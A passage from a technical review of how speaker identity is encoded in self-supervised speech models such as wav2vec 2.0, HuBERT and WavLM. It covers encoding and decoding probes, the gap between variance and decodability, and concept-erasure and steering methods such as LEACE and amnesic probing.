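The values average 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 120. The full set of features leaves 4 of that 120 unexplained, or 3.3%. Leaving out the speaker raises the unexplained share by 13.3 percentage points, and leaving out the phone raises it by 83.3, so the phone contributes about six times as much as the speaker.

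The features in this example do not overlap, since Ann and Ben say the same sounds, but real features often do. If Ann's voice were always high and Ben's always low, pitch would give the same information as the speaker columns, and leaving out either one would change nothing. The method measures only what a feature set adds to the others. Conditional probing controls for correlates in a similar way when decoding, but the encoding probe also measures the contributions of different properties on one scale.

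Shen and colleagues checked the overlap by predicting the speaker from the other features. A linear classifier was right 6.1% of the time with the acoustic features and 0.8% with the phonetic ones, against about 0.4% for always choosing the most common speaker. They conclude that such short stretches of sound contain almost no speaker characteristics. But identifying one person out of about 250 is hard. Pitch could separate most men from most women and still identify few individuals, and in WavLM-Large the largest difference between utterances varies with pitch and sex. The acoustic features may therefore account for some of the variance between speakers. Shen and colleagues also removed acoustics and speaker together, which shows how much the two explain jointly.

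### Perfectly decodable with almost no variance

A property can be easy to decode from a representation and still contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose each frame is a vector with 768 independent directions. Along 767 of them, the frames vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Along the last direction, Ann's frames cluster around +0.5 and Ben's around −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

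A linear probe can ignore the first 767 directions and put its boundary at zero on the last one. Each cluster is ten standard deviations from that boundary, so the probe is practically never wrong. But the difference between the speakers has a variance of only 0.5² = 0.25, out of a total of about 767. The speaker explains

0.25 / 767.25 ≈ 0.03%

of the variance, and leaving it out would raise the UV by 0.0003.

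Distinguishing more speakers takes only a few more directions. Eight such directions have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of plus and minus, enough to give each of the roughly 250 speakers in LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset a different one. A linear probe could identify all of them, although speaker identity would explain only 0.26% of the variance. An encoding probe might miss such a property entirely. When Shen and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten more random seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the differences in UV was less than 0.002 wide. That is precise enough for most purposes, but still wider than the 0.0003 in the two-speaker example.

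### What contributes to wav2vec 2.0

In the pretrained wav2vec 2.0, leaving out the acoustic or the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, even though the speaker could be decoded with 94.5% accuracy at layer 12. The order was the same in the checkpoint tuned for speech recognition, but the speaker contributed less than in the pretrained one. In the tuned checkpoint's upper layers, phonetics contributed more than in the pretrained checkpoint and acoustics less, as one would expect of a model that has learned to output text. The speaker could still be decoded from those layers with accuracy above the baseline.

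HuBERT and WavLM followed broadly similar trends, and tuning for speech recognition had a similar effect across the architectures and sizes that Shen and colleagues tested.

The checkpoint fine-tuned to identify speakers was very different in its upper layers. From about layer 7, leaving out acoustics or phonetics made hardly any difference, but leaving out the speaker raised the UV almost to 1. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of features explained nearly all the variance. The speaker's identity was therefore almost enough to predict the whole vector, whatever sound the person was making.

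Shen and colleagues' decoding probe could still recognise phones from these layers with better than baseline accuracy, which contradicts their description of the layers as encoding speaker identity "to the exclusion of any other information". Phones accounted for a negligible share of the variance, much like speakers in the eight-direction example.

The choice of recordings probably makes this result more extreme. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on LibriSpeech's 100-hour subset and then probed it on the same subset. Training a network to identify these speakers favors representations in which each speaker's frames are close together. Frames from speakers outside the training set may be more spread out. Refitting the encoding probe on the 40 speakers of dev-clean would show how far the result extends to new voices.

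### A speaker-tuned model that looks untuned

Shen and colleagues also tested a public version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for speaker identification and found, to their surprise, that it looked much like the pretrained model. They suggest this could be because its training data came from VoxCeleb instead of LibriSpeech, or because its fine-tuning may have differed from theirs.

The second reason is very likely correct, because the pretrained network was probably never fine-tuned. The model card, Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2-Base for Speaker Identification*, describes the model as a port of a system built for the SUPERB benchmark, which keeps the pretrained model frozen. The card also gives an accuracy of 75.18%, the same figure that *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) reports for wav2vec 2.0 Base.

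If the weights are frozen, the layers of the two models should produce the same vectors, and the encoding probe correctly found little difference. Comparing the weights in the two files would show whether they were frozen.

### How far to trust the size of a contribution

Leaving out a feature set also gives the regression fewer inputs, which alone could affect the score. To test this, Shen and colleagues kept the columns but shuffled their values across frames, so they no longer matched the vectors. The results were close to those from leaving the features out, in both the pretrained and the speaker-tuned model. The number of inputs alone evidently does not produce the gaps, though the control used only one random seed.

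A bigger problem is that a property appears to contribute more when its features describe it in more detail. Shen and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the 100 numbers that represent each word. With 25 numbers, the word features kept about 57% of their original contribution, and with ten they kept about 29%. Replacing the phone probabilities with a single label per frame similarly lowered the variance explained by the phonetic features.

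They did not repeat the compression test with the speaker columns, where it would mean something different. The speaker set has about 250 columns and the acoustic set 25, which would give the speaker set the advantage if only the number of columns mattered. However, the speaker columns are the same in every frame of a person's speech, while the acoustic measurements change from moment to moment. Comparing one property across models, as Shen and colleagues recommend, is safer than ranking different properties within a model. The finding that tuning for speech recognition reduces the speaker's contribution is therefore more reliable than the finding that acoustics contribute more than the speaker.

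A linear regression probably underestimates the speaker's contribution. In the example with Ann and Ben, the regression on the full set of features was off by 1 in every frame because Ann's two sounds are further apart (13 and 1) than Ben's (7 and −1). The regression can add one fixed shift for the speaker and another for the phone, but it cannot represent Ann's particular way of saying "s". This variation is counted as unexplained, although it distinguishes one speaker from another. Adding a column for every combination of speaker and phone would include it, but with 250 speakers and 40 phones, that would take 10,000 columns, with an average of about 23 frames for each in a dataset of 230,000.

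Some dimensions may also have far larger values than others, which complicates the measurement. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, examined a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model with 24 layers. In layer 12, the largest dimension had an average value of 90, the next largest 15, and the median dimension 0.9. Values in the largest dimension also varied widely.

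Shen and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the UV from squared errors summed over all dimensions, or calculated it for each dimension and averaged the results. The choice could change the ranking of features in any layer where one dimension has far more variance than the others. If one of 768 dimensions had 2,000 times the variance of each of the others, it would hold 72% of the total, and a UV based on summed errors would mostly describe that dimension. Averaging would give it a weight of only 1/768.

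The recordings limit the results too. Shen and colleagues used only read audiobooks. People vary their speech more in conversation, so a fixed shift per speaker would probably explain a smaller share of the variance there. The speaker columns also account for any constant effect of a reader's room and microphone. Shen and colleagues left out silent frames, where the speaker may be especially easy to identify.

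### Canonical correlation and representational similarity

Canonical correlation analysis is an older way to compare representations with labels. It finds the weighted sum of the vector's components and the weighted sum of the label columns that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Because the weights can take any size, a direction with little variance can score as highly as one with a lot. In the two-speaker example, the canonical correlation is √(0.25/0.2525) = 0.995, although the speaker explains only 0.03% of the variance. The method is therefore closer to measuring decodability than contribution. A common variant averages the correlations and gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation, but it gives the same result here because two speakers produce only one correlation.

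Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, used this variant to test why the two models differ. They pretrained HuBERT in its usual two rounds, with different target clusters in each, and trained versions with wav2vec 2.0's loss in each round. After the first round, the correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers. It dropped sharply there after the second round, and a third round of standard HuBERT lowered it further. Changing the loss had no comparable effect.

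This is stronger evidence about training targets than comparisons between released models, because the architecture and training audio stayed the same. It suggests that the content of the targets matters more than whether the model classifies them or picks them out from distractors. Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for as long as both HuBERT rounds combined, and it resembled the first-round models. Their result supports Shen and colleagues' finding of high speaker accuracy in the last layer of wav2vec 2.0, and it comes from different recordings and from averages over whole utterances.

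Representational similarity analysis compares pairs of items instead of fitting weights to labels. For every pair of frames, a researcher calculates how similar their vectors are and notes whether they share a speaker, then correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment is closely related. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that it resembles canonical correlation but gives more weight to directions of high variance. In its linear form, it scores the two-speaker example at only about 0.009 out of 1.

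Both kinds of measure can mislead. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a text model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before centred kernel alignment showed a larger difference than it did between two random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Weighted canonical correlation was instead too sensitive to the random seed: it showed a larger difference between the layer 7s of two models that differed only in their seed than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model.

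A method that requires no trained probe provides a check on the encoding results. Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations*, averaged the vectors over each spoken phone and measured whether examples of the same phone or speaker lay closer together than examples of different ones. In every representation they tested, examples clustered more by phone than by speaker, which agrees with the larger contribution that Shen and colleagues found for phonetics. Clustering by speaker increased in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, as Huo and Dunbar's results suggest it would.

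When Riera and colleagues rescaled every dimension to have the same variance, clustering by speaker improved slightly and clustering by phone worsened. The dimensions with the most variance therefore seem to favour phones, so a measure that weights dimensions by variance will tend to favour phones too.

### Does more variance mean more importance?

There is some reason to think that a property that moves the representation vector a long way affects later layers more than one that barely moves it. Each later layer begins with weighted sums of the vector's components, and with ordinary weights a larger movement changes those sums more. But training also sets the weights, so a later layer can put large weights on a minor direction and small ones on the rest, just as a probe does.

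A controlled experiment confirms that the variance a property explains can be a poor guide to how much a network needs it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, which it did perfectly on new inputs. The experiment used the same measure as an encoding probe, the *R*² of a regression from each property to the representation. In the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. Ranking them by variance would have made the simple property look about ten times as important, although the task required both equally.

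Lampinen and colleagues give reasons not to ignore variance. The simple property affected the network's output, and stronger signals can influence what a network learns next. Ignoring variance would also create a different bias, because much of a representation may be noise. In their small network, all but two dimensions of that layer had to be irrelevant to the output.

The link can be even weaker in a large model. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions held 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, a text model. Removing the variation along both did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. When Quemy added small changes of equal size to the vectors, changes along the eight directions with the most variance moved the model's predictions only about a fifth as far as changes in random directions.

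However, GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen text models that Quemy tested, the directions with the most variance were roughly the same as those with the most effect on the output. How well variance predicts importance therefore depends on the model and the layer, and results from text models cannot establish how well it does so in wav2vec 2.0.

A speech recogniser might ignore the little speaker information that remains in its upper layers, or it might rely on a minor direction to interpret an unusual voice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which is true, because they used their probe only to observe the model.

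## Removing speaker information to see what depends on it

If a model uses speaker identity, its output should change when that information is removed. To test this, a researcher can alter the vectors at one layer so that a probe can no longer predict the speaker, pass them through the rest of the model, and compare the output with the original. Several groups have erased speaker identity from speech models, but they tested the altered vectors with outside classifiers instead of running the rest of the model on them. The experiments that did run the rest of the model erased gender, pitch or text, not speaker identity.

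### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, a text model trained to predict words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the vectors of BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word from them. With nothing removed, it was right 94% of the time, largely because the input included the word it was predicting.

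Removing directions can lower accuracy whatever they contain, so the researchers repeated each test with the same number of random directions. A property counts as used only if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Dimensions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
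| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, yet removing this information did no harm. BERT's last step evidently does not need it, although an earlier layer might. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage that removal caused (rank correlation 0.085), but six is a small sample.

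The first row shows a limit of the random control. When 738 of 768 dimensions must be removed, hardly any of the representation is left, and a five-point gap between two models that both perform badly means little.

The result also depended on whether the word was hidden from the model. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in pretraining, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Similarly, a test of wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT on unmasked audio could miss speaker information that the model uses only when predicting hidden frames.

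### From projections to LEACE

The simplest way to erase speaker information is to remove the principal directions of the speakers' average vectors from every frame. Removing all of these directions makes the speakers' averages identical.

Iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues used, starts from a probe instead. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, remove the directions its weights use, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier beats chance. One round is often too few, because several directions can each partly reveal the property. Removing the 12 parts of speech in the table took 22 rounds. A probe for 40 speakers can use up to 40 directions per round, so 20 rounds could remove every dimension of a 768-number vector.

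LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no trained probe and no repetition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace each vector *x* with

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average vector, and *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the dimensions until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the whitened directions that covary with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result, which is the part of the vector that covaries with the labels. This edit changes the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that make the class averages equal.

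Suppose Ann and Ben speak equally often and each frame's vector has two numbers. The second is loudness, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and does not depend on who is speaking. The first is 0.8 times the loudness, plus 0.6 for Ann or minus 0.6 for Ben. The speakers' averages therefore differ only in the first number. Projecting out this direction sets the first number to zero, which also removes the loudness information in it, and the mean squared change is 1. LEACE replaces the first number with 0.8 times the loudness, which removes only the speaker's plus or minus 0.6, and the mean squared change is 0.36.

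Belrose and colleagues prove that if every class (here, every speaker) has the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that gives the same answer every time. This is because a linear classifier's average loss on a speaker's frames is at least its loss at that speaker's average vector. The result holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train probes. The paper also proves the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

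The guarantee covers only loss, not accuracy. If 90% of Ann's frames lie at +1 and 10% at −9, while 90% of Ben's lie at −1 and 10% at +9, both averages are zero. The rule "positive means Ann" is then right 90% of the time, but its few errors are so large that training would not favour it. The guarantee also applies only to the data from which the researcher computed the averages, which matters a great deal for speakers.

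### Collapsing the speaker directions of CPC

Liu and colleagues collapsed all 40 speaker directions in the larger of their two CPC models, using the same 40 LibriSpeech speakers to find the directions and to test the result. They trained linear probes on single frames and also measured phone discrimination without a probe, by checking whether the vectors for a sequence such as "aba" lie closer to those for another "aba" than to those for "apa". The table gives error rates, including those for a simpler method that subtracts each speaker's average vector.

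| Test | Original | Speaker average subtracted | Speaker directions collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speaker | 0.45% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Naming the phone | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Phone discrimination, same speaker | 3.38% | 3.39% | 3.24% |
| Phone discrimination, different speakers | 4.11% | 3.97% | 3.77% |

Collapsing the directions made the speaker much harder to identify, left the phone probe almost unaffected and slightly improved discrimination. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method removes nearly all the speaker information, but the speaker probe was still right 17.7% of the time, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

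That need not contradict the theorem, even though both methods should make the speakers' averages practically equal. Liu and colleagues trained the probe on half of each speaker's utterances, and the averages differ slightly within that half. Speakers may also differ in how their frames spread around the average, as in the example where a simple rule is right 90% of the time.

More speaker information remained when the directions came from other people. Liu and colleagues found 57 directions using 251 training speakers, then removed them from the recordings of the original 40 speakers. The speaker error was only 65.5%, so the probe still identified the speaker correctly in about a third of the frames. Subtracting each utterance's average removed slightly more speaker information, with an error of 69.0%, but helped phone discrimination less.

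These results show what outside tests can extract from the altered vectors, but they don't show whether CPC itself uses speaker information. CPC is trained to pick the true future frame from a set of distractors, which in this model come from the same speaker. To test whether it uses speaker information, a researcher could run CPC's prediction step on the collapsed vectors and compare its accuracy with that after removing 40 random directions instead.

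### Subtracting a predicted voice

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, remove the speaker without collapsing any direction. They compute a speaker embedding for each utterance with ECAPA-TDNN and compress it to 128 numbers, *d*. Linear regression on LibriSpeech's training recordings then predicts WavLM-Large's layer 15 vectors from *d*. For a new utterance, they subtract the prediction from each frame's vector *s*:

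*η* = *s* − (*A*ᵀ*d* + *b*),

where *A* and *b* come from the regression. Since *d* is the same for the whole utterance, every frame loses the same vector. The method resembles subtracting the utterance's average, except that it removes only what the speaker embedding predicts.

The subtraction lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying ten speakers who were not in the regression data from 82.3% to 55.7%. This is still well above the 10% expected by chance, and Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the speaker remain. With a different embedding, from the older speaker-recognition network Resemblyzer, accuracy fell only to 65.9%. Any speaker information the embedding omits stays in *η*. This probably includes much of a speaker's rhythm, because Carbonneau and colleagues found that embeddings of this kind represent it poorly. The subtraction may also remove traces of the microphone,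 which such embeddings do represent.

The researchers also tested the vectors in voice conversion, which re-creates a recording in another person's voice. They trained a new conversion network on each kind of vector. For one target voice, the converted speech had a word error rate of 3.8% with the altered vectors and 4.6% with the originals, and it sounded less like the source speaker with the altered vectors. The second target voice showed the same pattern. The test set had only 60 utterances, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement shows that removing speaker information helps a separate conversion network, but WavLM's own later layers never received the altered vectors.

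### Speakers the eraser has not met

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) examined why erasure works less well for new speakers. They used several methods to estimate 40 speaker directions in HuBERT's layer 11 from the 40 speakers in LibriSpeech's dev-clean set. They then trained linear probes on 40 other speakers. A probe on the full vectors identified a frame's speaker 79.9% of the time.

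| How they chose the directions | Speaker accuracy from those directions alone | Speaker accuracy after removing them | Phone accuracy from those directions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 77.4% | 57.7% |
| Weights of a logistic-regression probe | 47.3% | 63.0% | 26.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.8% | 63.6% | 11.7% |
| Principal directions of speaker averages | 18.1% | 54.3% | 61.3% |
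| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 11.7% |

LEACE removed no more speaker information than the principal directions did, and both left the speaker identifiable in more than half of the frames. But the directions LEACE found held far more information about the speaker than the principal directions, and hardly any about the phone. The principal directions held about as much phone information as random ones. Removing any of these sets raised the error of a phone probe on the remaining dimensions from 12.2% to at most 12.5%. HuBERT's phone information must therefore be spread over many directions, so an unchanged phone score does not show that the eraser removed only speaker information.

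When Naowarat and colleagues instead fitted LEACE to the recordings they used to train the probe, speaker accuracy fell to 2.7%, the score for always guessing the most common speaker. LEACE therefore works as intended on the data it is fitted to, but 40 average vectors can differ along at most 39 directions, and new voices also differ along others.

Using more speakers helped only when more dimensions were also removed. With directions from 1,172 speakers, accuracy on new speakers was 39.7% after removing 40 dimensions, 15.4% after removing 200, and 6.9% after removing 500. Removing 500 dimensions also raised the phone error from 12.2% to 17.1%, and removing 700 raised it to 36.6%.

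Some of the leakage may come from frames from the same utterance being in both the training and test sets, since the researchers split each speaker's frames 70:30 without saying whether they kept utterances whole.

Like the CPC and WavLM experiments, this one used outside probes and does not test what HuBERT uses, but it does affect how to design such a test. A researcher can fit the eraser to other utterances by the speakers in the test, which requires removing only 39 dimensions for 40 people. An eraser that works on any voice would have to remove hundreds of dimensions, and removing that many at random could also do serious damage, as it did in BERT.

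### Erasing gender inside a speech recogniser

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, erased gender rather than speaker identity and tested the models' own output. They used the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both fine-tuned to transcribe speech, and took the male and female labels from each dataset.

They applied LEACE to the output of the first transformer layer, passed the altered vectors to the second, fitted a new eraser there, and repeated this through the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call this procedure concept scrubbing. Fitting the erasers in sequence matters because each one changes the vectors that the next layer receives. The recogniser then transcribed the speech as usual. The table gives its word error rates.

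| Recogniser and recordings | Original | Gender erased |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of removing speaker information as slight in most cases. It is close to zero for wav2vec 2.0, but the number of errors rose by a substantial 40% for HuBERT on LibriSpeech.

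They report no control that erases a random direction, so the cause of HuBERT's extra errors is uncertain. With two classes, LEACE removes only one of the 1,024 dimensions at each layer, and removing a random one would probably have little effect. When Belrose and colleagues removed larger random subspaces from every layer of text models, most models got only slightly worse or no worse. So HuBERT probably uses something along the erased direction, which could be gender itself or something correlated with gender in these recordings, such as pitch.

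The wav2vec 2.0 result suggests that the recogniser can transcribe without a linearly readable signal of gender. This finding does not extend to speaker identity in general, because two women can differ in vocal tract length and accent, and a recogniser might adjust to those differences even if it does not use gender.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested where in the utterance gender was encoded, by training a separate probe at each of ten equally spaced frames from each recording. In the last four layers of both recognisers, probes on the middle frames did little better than chance, but probes on the first and last frames still predicted gender. In wav2vec 2.0's final layer, a probe trained on the first frame also worked on the last, so the two positions encode gender in a similar way.

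The first and last frames of a recording are often silent. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that speakers are easy to identify from silence added to a recording, and it may explain why erasure in the top layers does so little harm. If the frames that contain the words hold almost no linearly readable gender information, the eraser changes them very little.

### Does erasure remove too little?

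An eraser that hides speaker information from linear probes may still leave information that non-linear probes can detect. After Krishnan and colleagues erased gender from a layer's input, a small neural network could still detect it there, especially in the early layers. Each transformer layer contains non-linear steps, so the layer itself might recover gender too.

All but the last two layers evidently restored gender information after it was erased from their input. Linear probes on the erased input of an early layer performed near chance, but probes on the same layer's output predicted gender almost as well as in the untouched model. Gender information was therefore available through much of the recogniser's computation, so the unchanged word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 can't show that the early layers don't use it.

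Text models show similar recovery. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT and then probed the layers above it. With the words visible, removal from one of the first seven layers lowered accuracy in the layers above by only 6 to 13 points, while removal from later layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

Krishnan and colleagues erased the information at every layer, so a layer that restores it cannot pass it to the next in linear form. But a layer can still use the information it restores before the next eraser acts, and any remaining non-linear traces pass to later layers.

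A non-linear eraser might help. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to move each vector to the probe's boundary between the classes. This removes non-linear traces that this probe can detect, but another network might detect others. Belrose and colleagues report that erasers designed against one kind of non-linear classifier have worked poorly against others. They conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

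If erasure leaves traces of speaker information, the model may still rely on them, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the information is unused. A change larger than the one seen under suitable controls still shows that something in the removed part mattered.

### Does erasure remove too much?

The removed directions may also carry other information that the model needs. Removing random directions instead does not control for this, because they have no particular connection to the features that correlate with speaker identity.

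Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, ran into this problem with two speech language models, which take in audio and answer questions about it in text. Billa used LEACE at nine layers at once to remove two dimensions that encode pitch and energy. In Qwen2-Audio, this also made the transcript harder to decode, so a drop in the model's accuracy does not show that it uses pitch. In the other model, Ultravox, the transcript was almost as easy to decode as before. Its accuracy at sorting news stories by topic still fell from 82.9% to 70.0%, though topic should hardly depend on pitch. The recordings for this task were synthetic, and Billa suggests that the eraser may have removed something specific to synthetic speech.

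The Ultravox results also show why a control must remove as many dimensions as the erasure it is compared with. Accuracy at recognising emotion in natural speech fell from 40.8% to 37.7% after the acoustic erasure, but to 18.9% after random removal. The random control removed 159 dimensions and the acoustic eraser removed two, so the comparison cannot show whether pitch and energy matter for recognising emotion.

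Another of Billa's erasures, which removed 159 dimensions that predict the transcript, did have a matched random control. Accuracy on news topics fell to zero after this erasure, compared with 78.9% after random removal, so the model's own answers depend on the removed directions. But a model that had lost only the topic would still guess correctly about a quarter of the time among four options, so a score of zero suggests that it stopped producing valid answers.

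Elazar and colleagues propose a second control for damage to other features. After erasing a property, they give the model the correct label as an extra input and retrain only its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also destroyed something else. The same control could test whether the loss of gender information explains HuBERT's extra transcription errors. It would if supplying the speaker's gender and retraining the output layer brought the error rate back from 2.90% to about 2.07%. The researcher would also have to retrain that layer without the label, because retraining alone might repair some of the damage.

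A further weakness of methods that rely on a trained probe is that the probe can give weight to an irrelevant feature, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show this mathematically in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

Suppose the first number in a vector depends on the voice and the second on the sound, positive for "a" and negative for "s". Ann's frames are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and Ben's are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone separates the speakers perfectly, with the closest frames 1 unit from the boundary. But if a probe adds the two numbers, every frame is about 1.41 units from the boundary. Probes trained to maximise the distance to the closest frames therefore use the sum, and on separable data logistic regression tends towards the same solution if training continues long enough.

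Removing the direction of the sum turns both Ann's "a" and Ben's "s" into (0, 0). A recogniser that had used only the second number, and so never the voice, could no longer tell these two sounds apart. Its errors would increase, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on speaker information. LEACE would leave the second number unchanged, because Ann and Ben have the same average there. But if Ann had said "a" more often than Ben, their averages would have differed in the second number too, and LEACE would have removed some of the information about the sound.

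Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in practice by training text classifiers on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. They then removed that property by iterative nullspace projection. In an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two tasks with real tweets, it fell below 60% whenever the property was correlated with the correct answer (chance was about 50%). Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the false conclusion that these classifiers used the property. Stopping the projection early did not solve this, because the first rounds could make a classifier *more* sensitive to the property.

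Methods based on class averages do less damage to other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors by projecting out a single direction, the difference between the two class averages. Linear classifiers then recovered gender about as poorly as after 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and the relations between other words changed less.

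The choice of erasure method can change which layer appears to matter. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on each layer of BERT. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because it removed far fewer dimensions, but the comparison shows how easily damage caused by the erasure can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the erased information.

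Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any eraser on a classifier that cannot be using the property being erased. For speech, a researcher could freeze wav2vec 2.0 and train a new transcription layer on recordings of one person, so the layer cannot learn from differences between speakers. She would then erase speaker identity from the layer's input vectors and transcribe new recordings of the same person. If the word error rate rises, the eraser is removing something other than speaker identity, and a similar rise in an ordinary recogniser would not show that the recogniser uses speaker identity.

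## Changing speaker information inside the model: steering, patching and pruning

Erasure only removes speaker information. Researchers can also push a representation towards another kind of voice (steering), replace part of it with activity from another recording (patching), or delete parts of the network that respond to speakers (pruning). All three have been tried on speech models, but mostly with sex, accent, pitch or prosody instead of speaker identity. The studies also measured different outcomes: the sound from a synthesiser, the text from a recogniser, or the accuracy of a newly trained classifier. Only some of these outcomes can show that the model uses the information.

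### Steering WavLM's vectors into a synthesiser

Steering adds the same vector to every frame. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, the formula is

*x*′ = *x* + *ασv*,

where *v* is a principal direction of WavLM-Large's layer 6, *σ* is the standard deviation along it, and *α* sets the size of the push. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues had already correlated these directions with voice traits. They now passed the altered vectors to HiFi-GAN, a network that turns layer 6 vectors back into sound, and measured the traits again in the new recordings.

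Moving along the first direction varied the average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz, with little further change beyond four standard deviations either way. Loudness changed by about 5 dB over that range. Moving along the second direction varied loudness from 40 to 70 dB. The second and third formants and two measures of high-frequency content and noisiness also changed steadily, each along its own direction.

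The first formant, jitter, shimmer (small irregularities in loudness) and the ratio of harmonic to noisy sound did not change systematically. The first direction was the best match for both pitch and jitter, but pushing along it changed only the pitch. One explanation is that high and low voices in these recordings happened to differ in jitter, so a direction that tracks pitch also predicted jitter. Another is that HiFi-GAN cannot vary jitter in response to the vectors, even if they encode it.

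The experiment shows that HiFi-GAN's output depends on these directions. It does not test whether WavLM itself uses them, because layers 7 to 24 never received the altered vectors. Like a probe, HiFi-GAN is a separate network trained on frozen representations, but it outputs sound instead of a label. To test WavLM, a researcher could pass the altered vectors to layer 7 and measure how well the model still predicts masked frames.

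*Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) does run the rest of the model after steering, although the model is a speech synthesiser that imitates a sample voice. Steering away from a Chinese accent made the output sound more American, but also less like the original speaker according to a speaker-recognition network. The paper suggests that the network may be sensitive to accent. It is also possible that accent is part of what makes a voice recognisable, in which case no steering direction could remove the accent without making the voice less recognisable.

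### Steering speech recognisers

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether steering changes what a model does with speech. Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. If a recogniser's vectors reveal a speaker's group, moving them towards a group with fewer errors might reduce its errors for that speaker. Bourrel and colleagues tried this on three 24-layer recognisers: the Large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, both fine-tuned for transcription, and Whisper-medium, which OpenAI trained on transcribed speech from the start.

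They first trained linear probes on utterance averages from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, with different speakers in training and testing. The best layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94 for sex (chance 0.50), 0.54 to 0.70 for five accents (chance 0.19) and 0.35 to 0.40 for five age groups (chance 0.20). Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every group equally.

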